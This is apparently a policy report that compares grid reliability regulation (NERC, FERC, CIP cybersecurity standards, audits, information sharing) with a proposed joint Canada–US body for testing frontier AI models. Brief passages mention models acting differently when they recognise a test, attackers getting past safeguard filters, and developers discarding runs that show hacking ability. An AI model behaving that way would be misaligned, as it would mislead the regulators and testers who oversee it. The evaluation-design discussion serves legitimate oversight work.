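C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is the original amount. Suppose h is 12 and a dangerous capability first needs 10²⁶ operations. Two years later it needs 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold but still above Europe's. After about 40 months it would be below Europe's too.

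NERC could choose its data-centre threshold by calculating what share of total megawatts each option would cover. That would not work for AI because dangerous capabilities do not add up as megawatts do. A joint body could instead find the least training compute that had produced a model with a given capability, set the threshold well below it, and repeat the exercise every six months. If 4 × 10²⁵ operations were the least that had produced a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack, the threshold might be 10²⁵.

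A low threshold would cover many harmless models, so crossing it should only require the developer to notify the body and allow a short screening test. Only models that did well on that test would face a full dangerous-capability evaluation. The body would also need a rule to stop developers from splitting up training to stay under the threshold. NERC's draft counts a data centre's total load even if it has several grid connections, and an AI rule should likewise count all the training behind a model, including work by other companies on the model it was built from.

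### A materiality clause for AI

A materiality clause would let the joint body require tests of a model below the threshold if there was good evidence that it had a dangerous capability. Such evidence can change quickly. IFP reports that in March 2026 the best average result on a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower was 1.4 of seven steps. By May, a version of Mythos had completed all seven steps in three of ten attempts. A clause tied to results like these would apply based on a model's capabilities, regardless of who made it.

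An AI testing body might need to test a model to show that it had the right to test it. Grid engineers can usually simulate the loss of a power line before deciding whether the line matters. The AI body would have to start with outside evidence, such as public test scores, an incident report or the abilities of a similar model. That evidence could justify the screening test, and the result could justify the full evaluation.

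The clause should also cover models that matter as a group. Hundreds of small companies might adapt the same open model, each with too few users to attract attention, and all of them might inherit the same weakness in its safeguards. NERC registers the owners and operators of solar plants individually, but for AI it would be cheaper to test the shared model once and then check only the adaptations that seem likely to add dangerous capabilities.

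A power this broad could be abused, perhaps to burden a foreign competitor or a critic of the government. The body should have to give written reasons for each registration under the clause, and the registration should expire after a year unless the body renews it. Developers above the threshold should be able to ask for an exemption. For instance, a very large weather model might not need testing for hacking ability.

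An independent panel chosen by the two governments could hear appeals about whether a model met the technical criteria, which would give both countries the same answer. Each country's regulator and courts would decide appeals about whether its own law covered the developer, much as FERC decides what counts as local distribution.

The panel would have to decide appeals quickly, perhaps within 30 days. The screening test should go ahead during an appeal, because a government cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Other duties could wait, so that a small developer would not have to pay for a full evaluation before the panel hears its case. NERC has faced about two appeals a year, but that rate is a poor guide for AI, since frontier developers have more money at stake and a delay could make them miss a launch.

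### Foreign developers and open weights

American grid law covers any company that uses, owns or operates part of the network within the United States. An AI law could similarly cover any developer that offers its model to people in the country, wherever the developer is based. A French developer with customers in both Canada and the United States would then have one entry in a joint registry and legal duties in each country. If it had customers only in Canada, it would still have an entry but would have legal duties only there, although the United States could still use the test results.

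The two governments could require foreign developers to appoint a local representative and ban sales by any that refused. They could also order cloud companies in their territory to stop running those developers' models. But neither government could make a developer in China hand over an unreleased model if it did no business in either country. The joint body could test such a model only after release and, if the weights stayed private, only through the public version with its safeguards in place. The result might well understate what the model could do.

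The body could test an open-weight model after its release without the developer's help, as the institutes did in their joint exercises. The registry would therefore need to list models as well as companies, so that it could include models whose developers refused to cooperate. Developers that the regime can compel should have to register during training, because testing after release cannot prevent the first misuse.

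NERC's division of data-centre duties between owners and operators could also be useful here. The developer would be responsible for testing before release, while companies that run the model for large numbers of customers would have to report incidents and restrict dangerous uses. Someone who ran the model privately would still be outside the registry. The body could do little about such users beyond publishing a warning about the model's abilities, so that hospitals and software companies had some time to strengthen their defences.

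## How compliance is audited

After NERC registers a company, a Regional Entity must check whether the company follows the standards that apply to it. Auditors spend most of their time examining company records and checking that staff do what the records describe, because watching the grid is seldom enough. A line can run past an overgrown tree for years before it sags into the branches, and nobody may notice a badly maintained relay until it has to work.

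### One audit, from notice to report

The compliance audit is the most thorough monitoring method in the regime, according to NERC's *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2023). When a Regional Entity audits a company that operates transmission lines, it first sends a notification letter, normally at least 90 days ahead, that names the auditors and lists the requirements they will check. The company can object to an auditor who has a conflict of interest, such as a recent job with a rival.

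The company then sends its evidence. PRC-005-6, for example, sets maximum intervals for maintaining the relays that protect power lines. The auditors ask for a list of the company's relays, pick a sample and request the dated maintenance record for each relay in it. If a share f of the relays is overdue and the auditors pick n of them at random from a long list, their chance of catching at least one is about

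P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the relays are overdue, a sample of 30 gives the auditors a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 per cent are overdue, the chance drops to 26 per cent. Auditors who find nothing can be fairly confident that the company is not neglecting its relays in general, but they may easily have missed a few.

Interviews help auditors compare the paperwork with what people do. An auditor might ask a control-room operator how they would notice that the alarms had stopped working, then compare the answer with the written procedure. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about the server failures, but its operators did not. Auditors are more likely to find a gap like that by talking to both groups than by reading their manuals. On a site visit, auditors can also check whether a substation fence is intact or a control room is locked.

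Many audits take place off-site. NERC's reviewers found that one Regional Entity interviewed staff during on-site audits but much less during remote ones, so its remote audits relied more on documents.

At the end of an audit, the auditors tell the company which requirements it may have broken. They can also recommend improvements where it has complied. The company comments on a draft report before the Regional Entity issues the final one, and enforcement staff take over any possible violation. A clean report covers only the requirements the auditors checked, for a past period.

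### Breaches that companies report themselves

Audits uncover only a minority of violations. Most come to light because a company finds its own breach and reports it. Regional Entities also have several other ways of checking on companies:

- Self-certification: the company declares whether it complies with selected requirements. Half of the Regional Entities also ask for evidence, which makes this much like a small audit.
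- Spot check: auditors examine a few requirements at shorter notice, which in Québec is at least 20 days.
- Periodic data: the company sends specified information on a schedule or after an event. In Québec, owners of certain lines must report outages caused by vegetation within 20 days of the end of the quarter.
- Investigation: the Regional Entity looks into a complaint, a disturbance on the grid or some other sign of a violation.

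Syring reports in *Changes to MRO Compliance Self-Certifications* that the Midwest Reliability Organization stopped announcing in late 2025 which standards the coming year's self-certifications will cover. The change followed talks about making the regions more alike. It should make it harder for a company to tidy up only the records it expects to be asked for.

Complaints and investigations are rare. In 2020 and 2021, the six Regional Entities together logged about six complaints and carried out three investigations, although they oversaw well over a thousand companies. NERC's reviewers found that staff had closed some complaints too early, without addressing weaknesses that might have led to further violations.

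The regime relies heavily on companies to look for and report their own violations. A high share of self-reported violations may mean that companies are honest, but it could also mean that auditors miss a lot. It is hard to tell which from the number of reports alone, because a company that never checks its relays will have nothing to report.

### From identical audits to audits based on risk

First and Faugust recount that in the early years, Regional Entities audited every company with a given function against the same standards, whatever its size, location or likely effect on the grid. FERC had asked for uniform programmes because it considered them fair. Regional Entities documented violations just as thoroughly, so even a trivial breach with no fine could need a settlement agreement, the original report, a correction plan and proof that the company had carried it out. They received reports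 of more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone, and a backlog built up.

From 2009, FERC allowed shorter files for less serious violations. In 2014, NERC proposed applying the same idea to all monitoring. Under its Reliability Assurance Initiative, Regional Entities would decide what to check at each company based on how much that company could endanger the grid. FERC accepted the plan, with conditions, in February 2015.

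The process starts with an inherent risk assessment. Staff consider the company's equipment, location, connections to other networks and record of past violations. A utility whose lines carry large amounts of power between two regions would be rated a much higher risk than the owner of a single wind farm.

Staff can then review the company's internal controls, the routines it uses to prevent mistakes or catch them early. For relay maintenance, these might include software that warns when a test is due and a supervisor who follows up on the warnings. Auditors can reasonably check fewer maintenance records if they have good evidence that these controls work.

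The Regional Entity puts its conclusions into a compliance oversight plan for the company. The plan sets out which standards the auditors will check, by what methods and how often. It also draws on a yearly list of continent-wide priorities, which in 2024 included remote access to control systems, supply chains, extreme weather and inverter-based power plants. The priorities for 2026 are similar to those for 2025, according to the *2026 CMEP IP*, the joint monitoring plan of NERC and the Regional Entities.

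The initiative also introduced self-logging. A company with good controls can log minimal-risk violations and how it corrected them, instead of filing a separate report on each. The Regional Entity normally treats the logged items as "compliance exceptions": it records them and checks the correction but seeks no penalty. On average, only 8 per cent of companies had joined the programme by the time of NERC's 2022 review. Half of the Regional Entities handled logged items like ordinary self-reports, so companies had little reason to apply.

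### What FERC refused to give up

FERC supported using risk to decide where auditors should spend their time, but it would not let NERC stop reporting minor violations. NERC had wanted the Regional Entities to keep the files on these compliance exceptions and send it only a non-public summary, arguing that publishing trivial cases wasted resources. In February 2015 FERC required publication anyway, because other companies could learn from the cases and outsiders could see how NERC was using its discretion.

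A company also had to undergo a formal review of its internal controls before it could start self-logging. If the company repeated a violation, the Regional Entity would have to consider whether it still deserved the lenient treatment.

NERC had presented the initiative as already allowed under its existing rules. FERC disagreed and told NERC to write the main concepts into those rules and seek approval for significant changes. In a follow-up order that November, FERC (2015) recalled that it had not expected the rules to contain detailed procedures. NERC could therefore adjust its working methods without asking permission each time, but it needed approval to redesign the programme.

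In 2017 NERC asked FERC to let it stop publishing the exceptions that companies had logged themselves, arguing that they distracted the public from more serious cases. FERC refused. It also refused to let NERC treat some moderate-risk violations as compliance exceptions, because it wanted the response to reflect the difference in risk.

NERC made a broader request in September 2021. Its rules require an audit at least every three years of reliability coordinators (which oversee the grid across a wide area), balancing authorities (which keep supply and demand matched) and transmission operators (which run the high-voltage lines). NERC called fixed intervals "arbitrary" and asked to time these audits by current risk. It also asked to replace the monthly review of all compliance exceptions with periodic samples, and to relax the reporting of self-logged violations.

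FERC rejected all of these proposals on 19 May 2022. It held that they would prevent it from seeing much of NERC's enforcement and conflict with FERC's requirement for rigorous audits. NERC had also proposed that companies keep evidence for less time, which would have made the lack of a fixed audit period more worrying. FERC approved other parts of the package, including changes on training and confidential information, according to NERC's *Statement on FERC May Open Meeting Action* (2022).

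NERC had a point that auditing a well-run operator only because three years have passed may achieve little. But risk assessments can be wrong, and a fixed interval means that auditors eventually examine even the companies they have misjudged. Minor violations can also show that an assessment was wrong. A missed test at one substation may not matter much, but the same missed test at forty probably means that the company's maintenance system has failed.

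FERC has also kept asking for proof that the risk-based approach makes the grid more reliable. In 2014 it said the direct benefit of handling minor violations faster was hard to gauge. It ordered NERC to develop better measures in 2015, and in 2024 it ordered a full set for monitoring and enforcement. The approach saves work and makes sense, but after a decade its effect on reliability is still uncertain.

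In November 2024, NERC proposed a grace period after some new standards take effect, so that companies could share early problems without fear of a violation. It has not asked for less oversight since the 2022 decision.

### Who audits the auditors

NERC's rules require it to audit each Regional Entity at least once every five years and send the reports to the government authorities. In January 2021 FERC found that NERC had not completed these audits. FERC rejected the alternative kind of review that NERC wanted to use and ordered reports on all six Regional Entities by 30 June 2023.

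NERC's internal audit department did the work in 2022 with help from an outside audit firm, and FERC staff observed. The department's director reports to a committee of NERC's board, which gives the auditors some independence from the managers who supervise the Regional Entities day to day.

The auditors concluded that all six Regional Entities could do their jobs and found no serious breach of the rules. But they found that companies could receive quite different treatment depending on where they were. Some Regional Entities took more than two years to assess the risk of newly registered companies they expected to be low-risk. Some audit letters listed requirements that were not in the company's oversight plan and did not explain why. Regional Entities also had no process for tracking whether their auditors had completed the required training.

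In 2020 and 2021, the Regional Entities had oversight plans for only about 55 per cent of registered companies, because they had concentrated on those that the rules required them to audit every three years. FERC's refusal to drop the three-year rule looks wise, since NERC asked for the change when almost half of the companies had no risk-based plan to replace it.

NERC's auditors made 32 recommendations to the Regional Entities, which had completed 21 of them by May 2023. The auditors rated none of the underlying problems as high-risk. All six Regional Entities now use the same software, Align, for monitoring and enforcement, which should reduce some of the differences between them.

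Independent auditors review NERC's own monitoring programme at least every three years. FERC also checks a sample of minor cases each year, so it can see how the Regional Entities made their decisions without relying entirely on NERC's account.

### A New York organisation in Québec

The NPCC, which monitors companies in Québec, is a non-profit corporation under New York law. According to Hydro-Québec's *Compliance monitoring and enforcement in Québec*, at the start of each yearly cycle NERC announces which standards its programme will cover, the NPCC adds any regional ones, and the Régie de l'énergie consults both before publishing a plan for the province.

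The NPCC drafted the 2024 plan, and the Régie approved it on 29 November 2023. The plan, the Régie de l'énergie's *Québec Reliability Standards Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program Implementation Plan* (2023), contains 32 entries for standards that the NPCC would watch most closely. Half of these were additions for Québec. Many of them dealt with a problem the NPCC had noticed in the province, where companies did not always carry out their own compliance programmes properly.

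The most important operators in Québec are audited at least every three years, and other companies at least every six. In 2024 the NPCC planned six audits, all off-site, of five wind farms and one transmission company, and no self-certifications. It can do a spot check if the Régie authorises or requests one. Companies report their own violations through the Régie's online system, so the regulator has the records even though a foreign organisation analyses them.

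If the NPCC thinks a company has broken a standard, it gives the company at least 20 days to respond. It then reports its findings to the Régie and can recommend a sanction. The company can argue its case again before the Régie decides. For a low-risk breach, the NPCC can recommend a simpler procedure with no penalty, but the company must correct the problem to the Régie's satisfaction.

The Régie gets experienced auditors this way without employing them all itself, but it may never hear of a violation that the NPCC misses. In NERC's 2022 review, the NPCC received 11 of the 32 recommendations, more than any other Regional Entity, and six were still open the following May. The number may partly reflect how the auditors divided up the problems, but it is still a good reason for the Régie to keep its contractual right to have NERC audit the NPCC's work in the province.

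Canada's federal regulator, the Canada Energy Regulator, has a looser arrangement with the NPCC. Their *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in May 2026, covers power lines that cross the border. They agreed to talk at least once a year and to share information, including confidential information if both consent. The agreement is not legally binding, and either side can leave with 60 days' notice.

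Neither party may pass on the other's confidential information without permission, unless the law of its own country requires it. That exception would matter much more for AI. For instance, a Canadian institute could promise to keep an American model's test results secret, but a Canadian court might order it to disclose them.

### What an auditor could check at an AI developer

A joint AI testing body could copy much of the NERC audit. If a binding protocol required developers to run specified tests before releasing a model, an auditor could ask for the dated logs and regrade a sample of test transcripts. The auditor could also compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models' weights to confirm that they match. Interviews would help show whether the testers had enough time and whether anyone had pressed them to change a result.

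An audit can show whether a developer followed a procedure. It cannot show whether the procedure brought out everything the model could do:

| Subject | What an auditor could check now | What testers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedure | Whether the developer ran the required tests, with enough attempts, before release | Whether better instructions or tools would raise the score |
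| Records | Whether the logs are complete and come from the released model | Whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test |
| Safeguards | Whether the filters are on and staff review the requests they flag | How often a skilled attacker gets past the filters |
| Staffing | Whether trained people ran the tests and could delay a release | Whether they were skilled enough to find the model's limits |

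Audits of this kind would still improve the measurements. An auditor reviewing a sample of failed attempts could find faults, such as the wrong file name in the institutes' joint exercises, before a government relied on the score. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028, which should give auditors some practice with the records, though perhaps not with the measurements.

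A three-year interval would be far too long, because a developer may release several models in one year. The joint body could audit the tests for every major release and examine each large developer's whole programme once a year. The yearly audit should go ahead even if the developer looks low-risk, for the same reason FERC kept the three-year rule.

Developers could log small departures from the protocol without filing a formal report on each, but the joint body should see every entry. Suppose a developer discards a few test runs because a tool crashed. Each discard looks harmless by itself, but if the model was doing well at a hacking task in most of those runs, the published score would be too low, and nobody could tell without the full log. NERC's proposed grace period could also be useful. For the first few months of a new protocol, developers could report that a test did not work without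 risking a penalty for failing to complete it.

### Measuring what a model can do

A NERC auditor can usually compare a company's evidence with a written requirement. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the testers have to produce the evidence themselves, and their findings depend on how much effort they put in.

The formula for sampling relays shows part of the problem with testing AI models. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of completing a cyberattack on each attempt, testers who try ten times have a 65 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who tried a hundred times would almost certainly succeed. More attempts would solve this, but they would not make up for poor instructions or the wrong tools. An auditor's skill does not change a relay's maintenance date, but a better tester may raise a model's success rate from 10 per cent to 50.

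A developer could keep perfect records of a weak test and pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. Until testers agree on how to draw out a model's full ability, the joint body should run the most important tests itself and use audits mainly to check the developer's own work.

Some NERC standards do require a measured result. BAL-003-2, on frequency response, sets a target for each balancing authority. The target is a negative number because power has to rise when frequency falls. The authority's measured response over the year must equal the target or be more negative. If the target were −100 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, a result of −120 would pass and −80 would fail. Auditors can check this because the standard also specifies how to calculate the result.

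AI tests could move in the same direction one at a time. Computer break-ins are a good place to start because a task can have a clear end point, such as obtaining a hidden file. Anyone with the transcript can see whether the model reached it. Results are harder to judge when the test is whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Testers cannot safely let someone build the weapon, so they must use substitutes, such as expert questions or harmless laboratory work, and experts may disagree about how much a good score on those means.

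### Relying on another country's test

The Régie can rely on evidence from a New York organisation because the audited companies are in Québec. If it doubts a finding, it can hear from the company directly and demand a correction. A Canadian regulator that doubted an American test of an unreleased model would usually have no such power over the developer or the laboratory. The joint agreement would need to give it the right to see the protocol and transcripts, send observers and repeat part of the test.

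Repeating a small part of the test would catch only large errors. If two teams each run n separate tasks from the same pool, and the model's true success rate is p, chance alone will usually keep the difference between their scores within

d = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If the true rate is 30 per cent and each team runs 100 tasks, d is about 13 percentage points. The Americans could report 25 per cent and the Canadians 37 per cent without either having made a mistake. To bring d down to 5 points, each team would need about 650 tasks, which would be expensive for tasks that take an agent hours.

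Auditing the other country's test would often be cheaper than repeating it. Canadian staff could regrade a few hundred randomly chosen American transcripts and look for broken tools or missing runs. They would need access to all the transcripts, not a selection the Americans had made. For a classified test, this might be impossible unless Canada had staff with the right clearance. A summary from the US government would be a poor substitute, because officials at the American institute have been asked to report informally to the White House.

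Canada could rely more easily on an American finding that a model is dangerous than on a finding that it is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, Canadian experts can confirm what it can do from the set-up and a recording of one successful attempt, but if it fails, they have to judge whether the Americans tried hard enough. The two governments could therefore agree to act immediately on each other's findings of danger, and save their audits and repeat tests for models that the other country has cleared.

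## Cybersecurity standards and confidential information

The grid regime has faced the same conflict between sharing and secrecy since it began. Utilities in both countries need to know about weaknesses in the systems they depend on, but that information could also help someone plan an attack. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require companies to secure their control systems and protect information about them. Regulators in both countries have had to decide how much of the information they receive they can share.

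### High, medium and low impact

A company starts by working out which of its devices the CIP standards cover. A device counts if its failure or misuse would harm the operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A computer that can open circuit breakers qualifies, but one that prints bills does not. The definition ignores backups, so a company cannot leave out a server because it has a spare. The company then groups the devices into systems and rates each system by how much damage an attacker could do by taking it over. FERC (2026) describes the ratings in a notice about the paperwork the standards involve:

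| Rating | Typical systems | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large control centres | Most CIP requirements |
| Medium | Smaller control centres, ultra-high-voltage transmission, large substations and power stations | Most CIP requirements |
| Low | All other covered systems | A shorter set of controls in CIP-003 |

The family now runs from CIP-002, on the ratings themselves, to CIP-015. Apart from CIP-014, on physical attacks, the main duties for high- and medium-impact systems are:

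- Access: train staff, check their backgrounds, control who can enter the rooms, and put the systems behind a guarded electronic boundary.
- Maintenance: install security patches, keep out malicious software, and look for weaknesses and unauthorised changes.
- Incidents: report attacks, respond to them, and have a plan for restoring the systems.
- Information: protect documents about the systems and the data that control centres send each other.
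- Suppliers: manage the risk that bought-in equipment, software or services bring in a weakness.
- Network monitoring: watch for unusual activity inside the electronic boundary, in case an intruder has already got past it.

Most covered systems have a low rating, and their owners have much less to do. For example, the owner of a small wind farm needs a plan for responding to cyberattacks and must be able to detect and cut off a supplier's remote connection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) traces the remote-connection requirement to a standard FERC approved in March 2023. Enforcement of that standard began on 1 April 2026, according to Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* (2026).

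### From 2008 to the 2026 approvals

FERC approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008. The present structure dates from November 2013, when FERC approved version 5, which it still calls the last major revision. Version 5 required companies to rate all their covered systems. NERC also replaced rules about particular technologies with rules about the results companies must achieve. A company can therefore adopt a better tool without waiting for a new standard, but its auditors must then judge whether an unfamiliar method is good enough.

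The physical security standard was developed faster. After an attack on a California substation in April 2013, FERC ordered the standard on 7 March 2014 and approved it on 20 November, less than nine months later.

On 19 March 2026 FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards for companies that run several simulated computers on one physical machine, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). When it proposed the change, FERC explained that the existing standards assumed companies kept their hardware and software on site. A rule about the locked room around a computer is hard to apply to a simulated computer, which is a file that can move between machines. NERC had asked for approval in July 2024, and the new versions take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC also approved a new definition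 of "control center", which FERC (2026) expects will help companies identify their most important sites.

The most significant of the March approvals may be CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for low-impact systems. An attacker could do great harm by disabling many small sites at once, even though losing one would do little, as with the solar farms that disconnect at the same moment. A small site can also give an intruder a way into a more important one. The new standard requires owners to check the identity of remote users, protect passwords and other login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic to, from or between sites with outside network connections.

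The standard took almost three and a half years to go from review to approval. NERC published the review behind it in October 2022 and filed the text in December 2024, and FERC approved it 15 months later. On the same day, FERC also approved CIP-003-10, the version that this standard was already due to replace.

### Paperwork and delay

Critics complain that the CIP standards reward good record-keeping more than good security. FERC estimates that companies spend 833,369 hours a year on the associated paperwork, at a cost of $64.4 million. Spread over the 1,579 companies in its largest category, that is about 530 hours each, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. This burden is modest for a large utility but may be noticeable for a small one. Paperwork hours also don't show whether the rules work. RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) reported that specialists at a Texas workshop warned utilities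 that compliance alone would not make them secure.

The complaint that the standards haven't kept up with the threat has stronger support, partly because NERC agrees with much of it. In January 2026, NERC published the CIP Roadmap, a review of the whole family of standards. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that conditions on the grid were changing faster than NERC could revise its standards. Georgoulis notes in *CIP Roadmap* that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, which have the fewest protections.

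Data centres show how such gaps persist. When NERC asked for comments on its first data-centre standards, only the Texas grid operator raised the CIP standards directly, and it suggested leaving them for a later phase. IFP points out that the drafting team then left cybersecurity out of its first set of priorities without saying when it would return to the subject.

Two commenters on CIP-003-11, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that it required owners of low-impact systems to detect intruders but set no deadlines for dealing with them. Haddad cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that stays hidden inside networks, and asked FERC to send the standard back. FERC replied in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) that owners must already have response plans and that NERC was preparing further guidance. FERC was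 probably right not to delay useful protections, but the objection about deadlines has merit, because guidance is not binding and detecting an intruder does little good if the owner can take as long as it likes to respond.

The usual defence of the standards is that they provide a minimum level of security everywhere, which companies can build on. Ball told Congress in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025) that no cyberattack had yet cut off power to customers in North America, and NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident for 2025. These facts are encouraging, but they are weak evidence for the standards because Chinese groups have gone undetected in other industries' networks for years. Some attackers may already be inside the grid's networks, waiting for a reason to cause damage.

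### Naming the companies that break the rules

On 25 January 2019 NERC filed a notice of penalty against a company it did not name. The company had agreed to pay $10 million to settle 127 security violations, then a record penalty for such violations. SecurityWeek reported that 13 were serious and that NERC classed the vast majority as moderate or medium. The previous record was $2.7 million, paid by the California utility PG&E after it left sensitive grid diagrams on the public internet for ten weeks.

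*Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified the company as Duke Energy, citing industry sources. Duke would not comment. NERC refused to name the company while its security overhaul was still under way, in case the work uncovered more gaps that an attacker could use.

NERC's 765-page file on the case described poor patching and careless handling of laptops and other portable devices, though none of the violations caused an outage. NERC blamed managers who took too little interest and a company structure that separated compliance from security. That finding partly supports the critics of paperwork. But the company's own reports and routine audits had revealed the problems, and the consultant Earl Shockley thought a company careless about the rules was likely to be careless about safety too.

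The consumer group Public Citizen asked FERC to make NERC name the utility (*FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty*). Power companies' trade associations argued for more secrecy, telling FERC and NERC in October 2019 that openness could help "malicious actors" as well as the public.

NERC used to publish CIP penalty notices with the company's name and other details blacked out. In 2020, Utility Dive reported, the staff of FERC and NERC agreed with the companies and decided to treat all such filings as confidential infrastructure information, and NERC stopped posting even the redacted versions. FERC had refused to let NERC keep minor violations out of public view, but it accepted almost complete secrecy for cybersecurity.

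Michael Mabee asked FERC for violators' names under the US Freedom of Information Act, then sued the agency in November 2019. In its *Eighth Determination Letter* (2020), FERC refused to release names from one group of cases, arguing that disclosure could endanger lives and that a 2015 law protected the information. In *5th Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025), Mabee replied that the names of companies that had already fixed their violations were not sensitive, and cited statements from four security experts. The court had not decided the case by then.

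NERC had good reason to keep Duke's name secret in 2019, when the company was still finding weaknesses, but the case for permanent secrecy is much weaker. Once a company has replaced the faulty equipment and an auditor has checked the work, publishing its name gives an attacker little help and lets customers and state regulators know which management failed. NERC could have withheld the name for a fixed period, then published it with a short description of the violation.

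### How warnings reach Canadian utilities

NERC has run the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) since 1999. Its staff watch for threats around the clock, and it serves more than 1,900 member and partner organisations across North America. Its members supply over 85 per cent of the continent's electricity meters.

Suppose a utility in Ohio notices a strange login through a supplier's account. It can report this to E-ISAC by telephone, e-mail or secure website, and under E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), members can post with or without their names. Analysts compare the report with others and with threat information from governments and security firms, then post a warning with the technical signs of the intrusion and advice on blocking it. A member utility in Manitoba can search its own records for the same signs. Each item carries a colour code that limits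 how widely recipients may share it. For urgent threats, E-ISAC sends a bulletin or holds an industry-wide call, often within hours.

Companies have reason to be open with E-ISAC because NERC keeps it separate from its enforcement staff. Reporting is voluntary, and a utility can disclose a weakness to E-ISAC without disclosing it to an auditor. NERC is also a private organisation, so the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to its records.

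Some of the centre's analysts have security clearances and work with government analysts on classified threats. A programme it runs with the US Department of Energy sends participating utilities classified and unclassified warnings. The centre passes some of the programme's findings, such as the technical signs of an attack, to members outside it. The programme began reporting on Volt Typhoon in October 2022, seven months before the group became public knowledge. NERC's review of low-impact systems also dates from October 2022, but its recommendations became an approved standard only in 2026. Sharing information can warn companies in time, but they may ignore the warning, so it works best alongside binding rules.

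Ontario has a second channel through its grid operator, IESO, which works with E-ISAC and has worked with the federal government's Canadian Centre for Cyber Security since 2018. According to IESO's *Partnerships*, the resulting service, Lighthouse, gives utilities threat information in near real time, and participating utilities help IESO see attacks across the province. Gowling WLG's *Cyber breaches in the Canadian power utility sector* explains that participating utilities must report a cyber incident to IESO by the end of the next business day.

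If a political dispute cut off warnings from the United States, Ontario would still have its own analysts, contacts and reporting rules. It would lose much of the American intelligence, but it would not have to build a new system during a crisis.

### Confidential data after a cross-border outage

Even FERC has limited access to NERC's data. In 2016 it ordered NERC to give its staff access to three databases, covering failures of power lines, failures of power stations and protective equipment that operated wrongly. NERC and most of the industry objected, partly out of fear that companies would share less with NERC if FERC could see everything they sent. FERC's *Availability of Certain North American Electric Reliability Corporation Databases to the Commission* (2016) therefore gives FERC access only to data that companies must provide about facilities in the United States, which excludes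 Canadian data.

In September 2012, FERC and a working group of Canada's federal, provincial and territorial governments (the FPT Group) endorsed their non-binding *Principles for Data Sharing* for investigations of cross-border blackouts. The principles cover investigations led by NERC or by a Regional Entity that works in both countries. Under them, each affected government authority should have the chance to send observers.

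Suppose a fault in Michigan spreads to Ontario, and investigators want to show a FERC observer the confidential relay settings of an Ontario utility. They normally need written consent from both the utility and the Ontario authority responsible for it. Either can refuse but must explain why in writing. If both agree, the observer can see the settings but cannot keep notes on them, because the equipment is outside FERC's jurisdiction. Observers must also disclose any law that might prevent them from keeping information secret. They cannot help write the investigators' report or sign it. The final analysis of the blackout should be public, with the confidential parts removed.

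The ban on keeping notes protects confidential information from freedom-of-information requests, since a court cannot make an agency release a record it does not have. But the ban also makes it hard for the agency to check a finding months later. The consent rule has a bigger weakness, because a utility whose mistake caused the blackout could refuse to let the other country see the evidence.

The Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference reported in 2015 that officials and NERC had turned the principles into a draft protocol that each authority could adapt. It also noted that no blackout as large as the one in 2003 had happened since, so there was little evidence of how well the arrangement would work in an emergency.

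### Who could see what in a joint AI body

A joint AI testing body would hold information that is easier to misuse than most of what NERC holds. Instructions that get past a popular model's safeguards could work for anyone with an account, in any country, until the developer fixes the weakness, whereas a flaw in one substation's defences helps an attacker only at that substation. The body would also hold test questions about weapons and have access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed.

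The two governments could agree in advance who may see each kind of material:

| Material | Access for the other country | What the body could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | Named testers, working in a secure facility without a copy of the weights | That a test took place, once the model is released |
| Hazardous test questions | Approved specialists in the subject | The subject, the number of questions and a few harmless examples |
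| Transcripts of successful attacks | Testers and auditors from both governments | The success rate, with details only after a fix |
| Final finding | Both governments, in full | The score, its uncertainty and an outline of the method |
| Breach of the testing rules | Both governments, in full | The developer's name and the rule it broke |

The consent rule from 2012 would not work for AI. Nearly all the leading developers that Canada would want to examine are American, so either the developer or the US government could block Canadian testers. Developers should instead have to consent when they register with the body, and a government that wanted to withhold particular material should have to give a reason within a few days. The other country could then treat the finding as incomplete and refuse to rely on it.

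The ban on keeping notes would also cause trouble, because Canadian auditors would need to regrade American transcripts and consult them again if the model later caused harm. The body could store the transcripts on its own secure computers in both countries and let each government's staff work on them there, so neither agency would need its own copy. The law that set up the body would have to specify whether freedom-of-information requests could apply to records on those computers. Without such a rule, Canadian or American courts might decide this case by case, and developers would probably share as little as possible in the meantime.

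Security clearances would limit sharing even between friendly governments. A clearance makes a person eligible to see secret material, but the government that owns the material still decides whether that person needs it. A Canadian tester with a high clearance could therefore be excluded from an American test that used intelligence about a foreign hacking group. Adopting E-ISAC's practice of issuing unclassified warnings based on classified work would help. The testing body could run its standard tests outside the classified system, restrict access to the dangerous parts, and use classified facilities only for tests that depend on intelligence. If officials classified the whole programme, Canada could not check the scores it received.

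Developers would have their own reasons for secrecy, since a transcript could reveal how a company builds its agents or what tools they use, and rivals would pay for such trade secrets. The problem would be worse if the body borrowed engineers from those rivals. The body could let these engineers advise on test methods but deny them access to other companies' models. It could also bar its own testers from joining a competitor for a year or so. Under the 2012 principles, a company can mark any information it reasonably believes is confidential. An AI developer could use such a loose rule to hide an embarrassing result, so the body should decide for itself which claims of trade secrecy to accept, and it should not accept a bad score as a trade secret.

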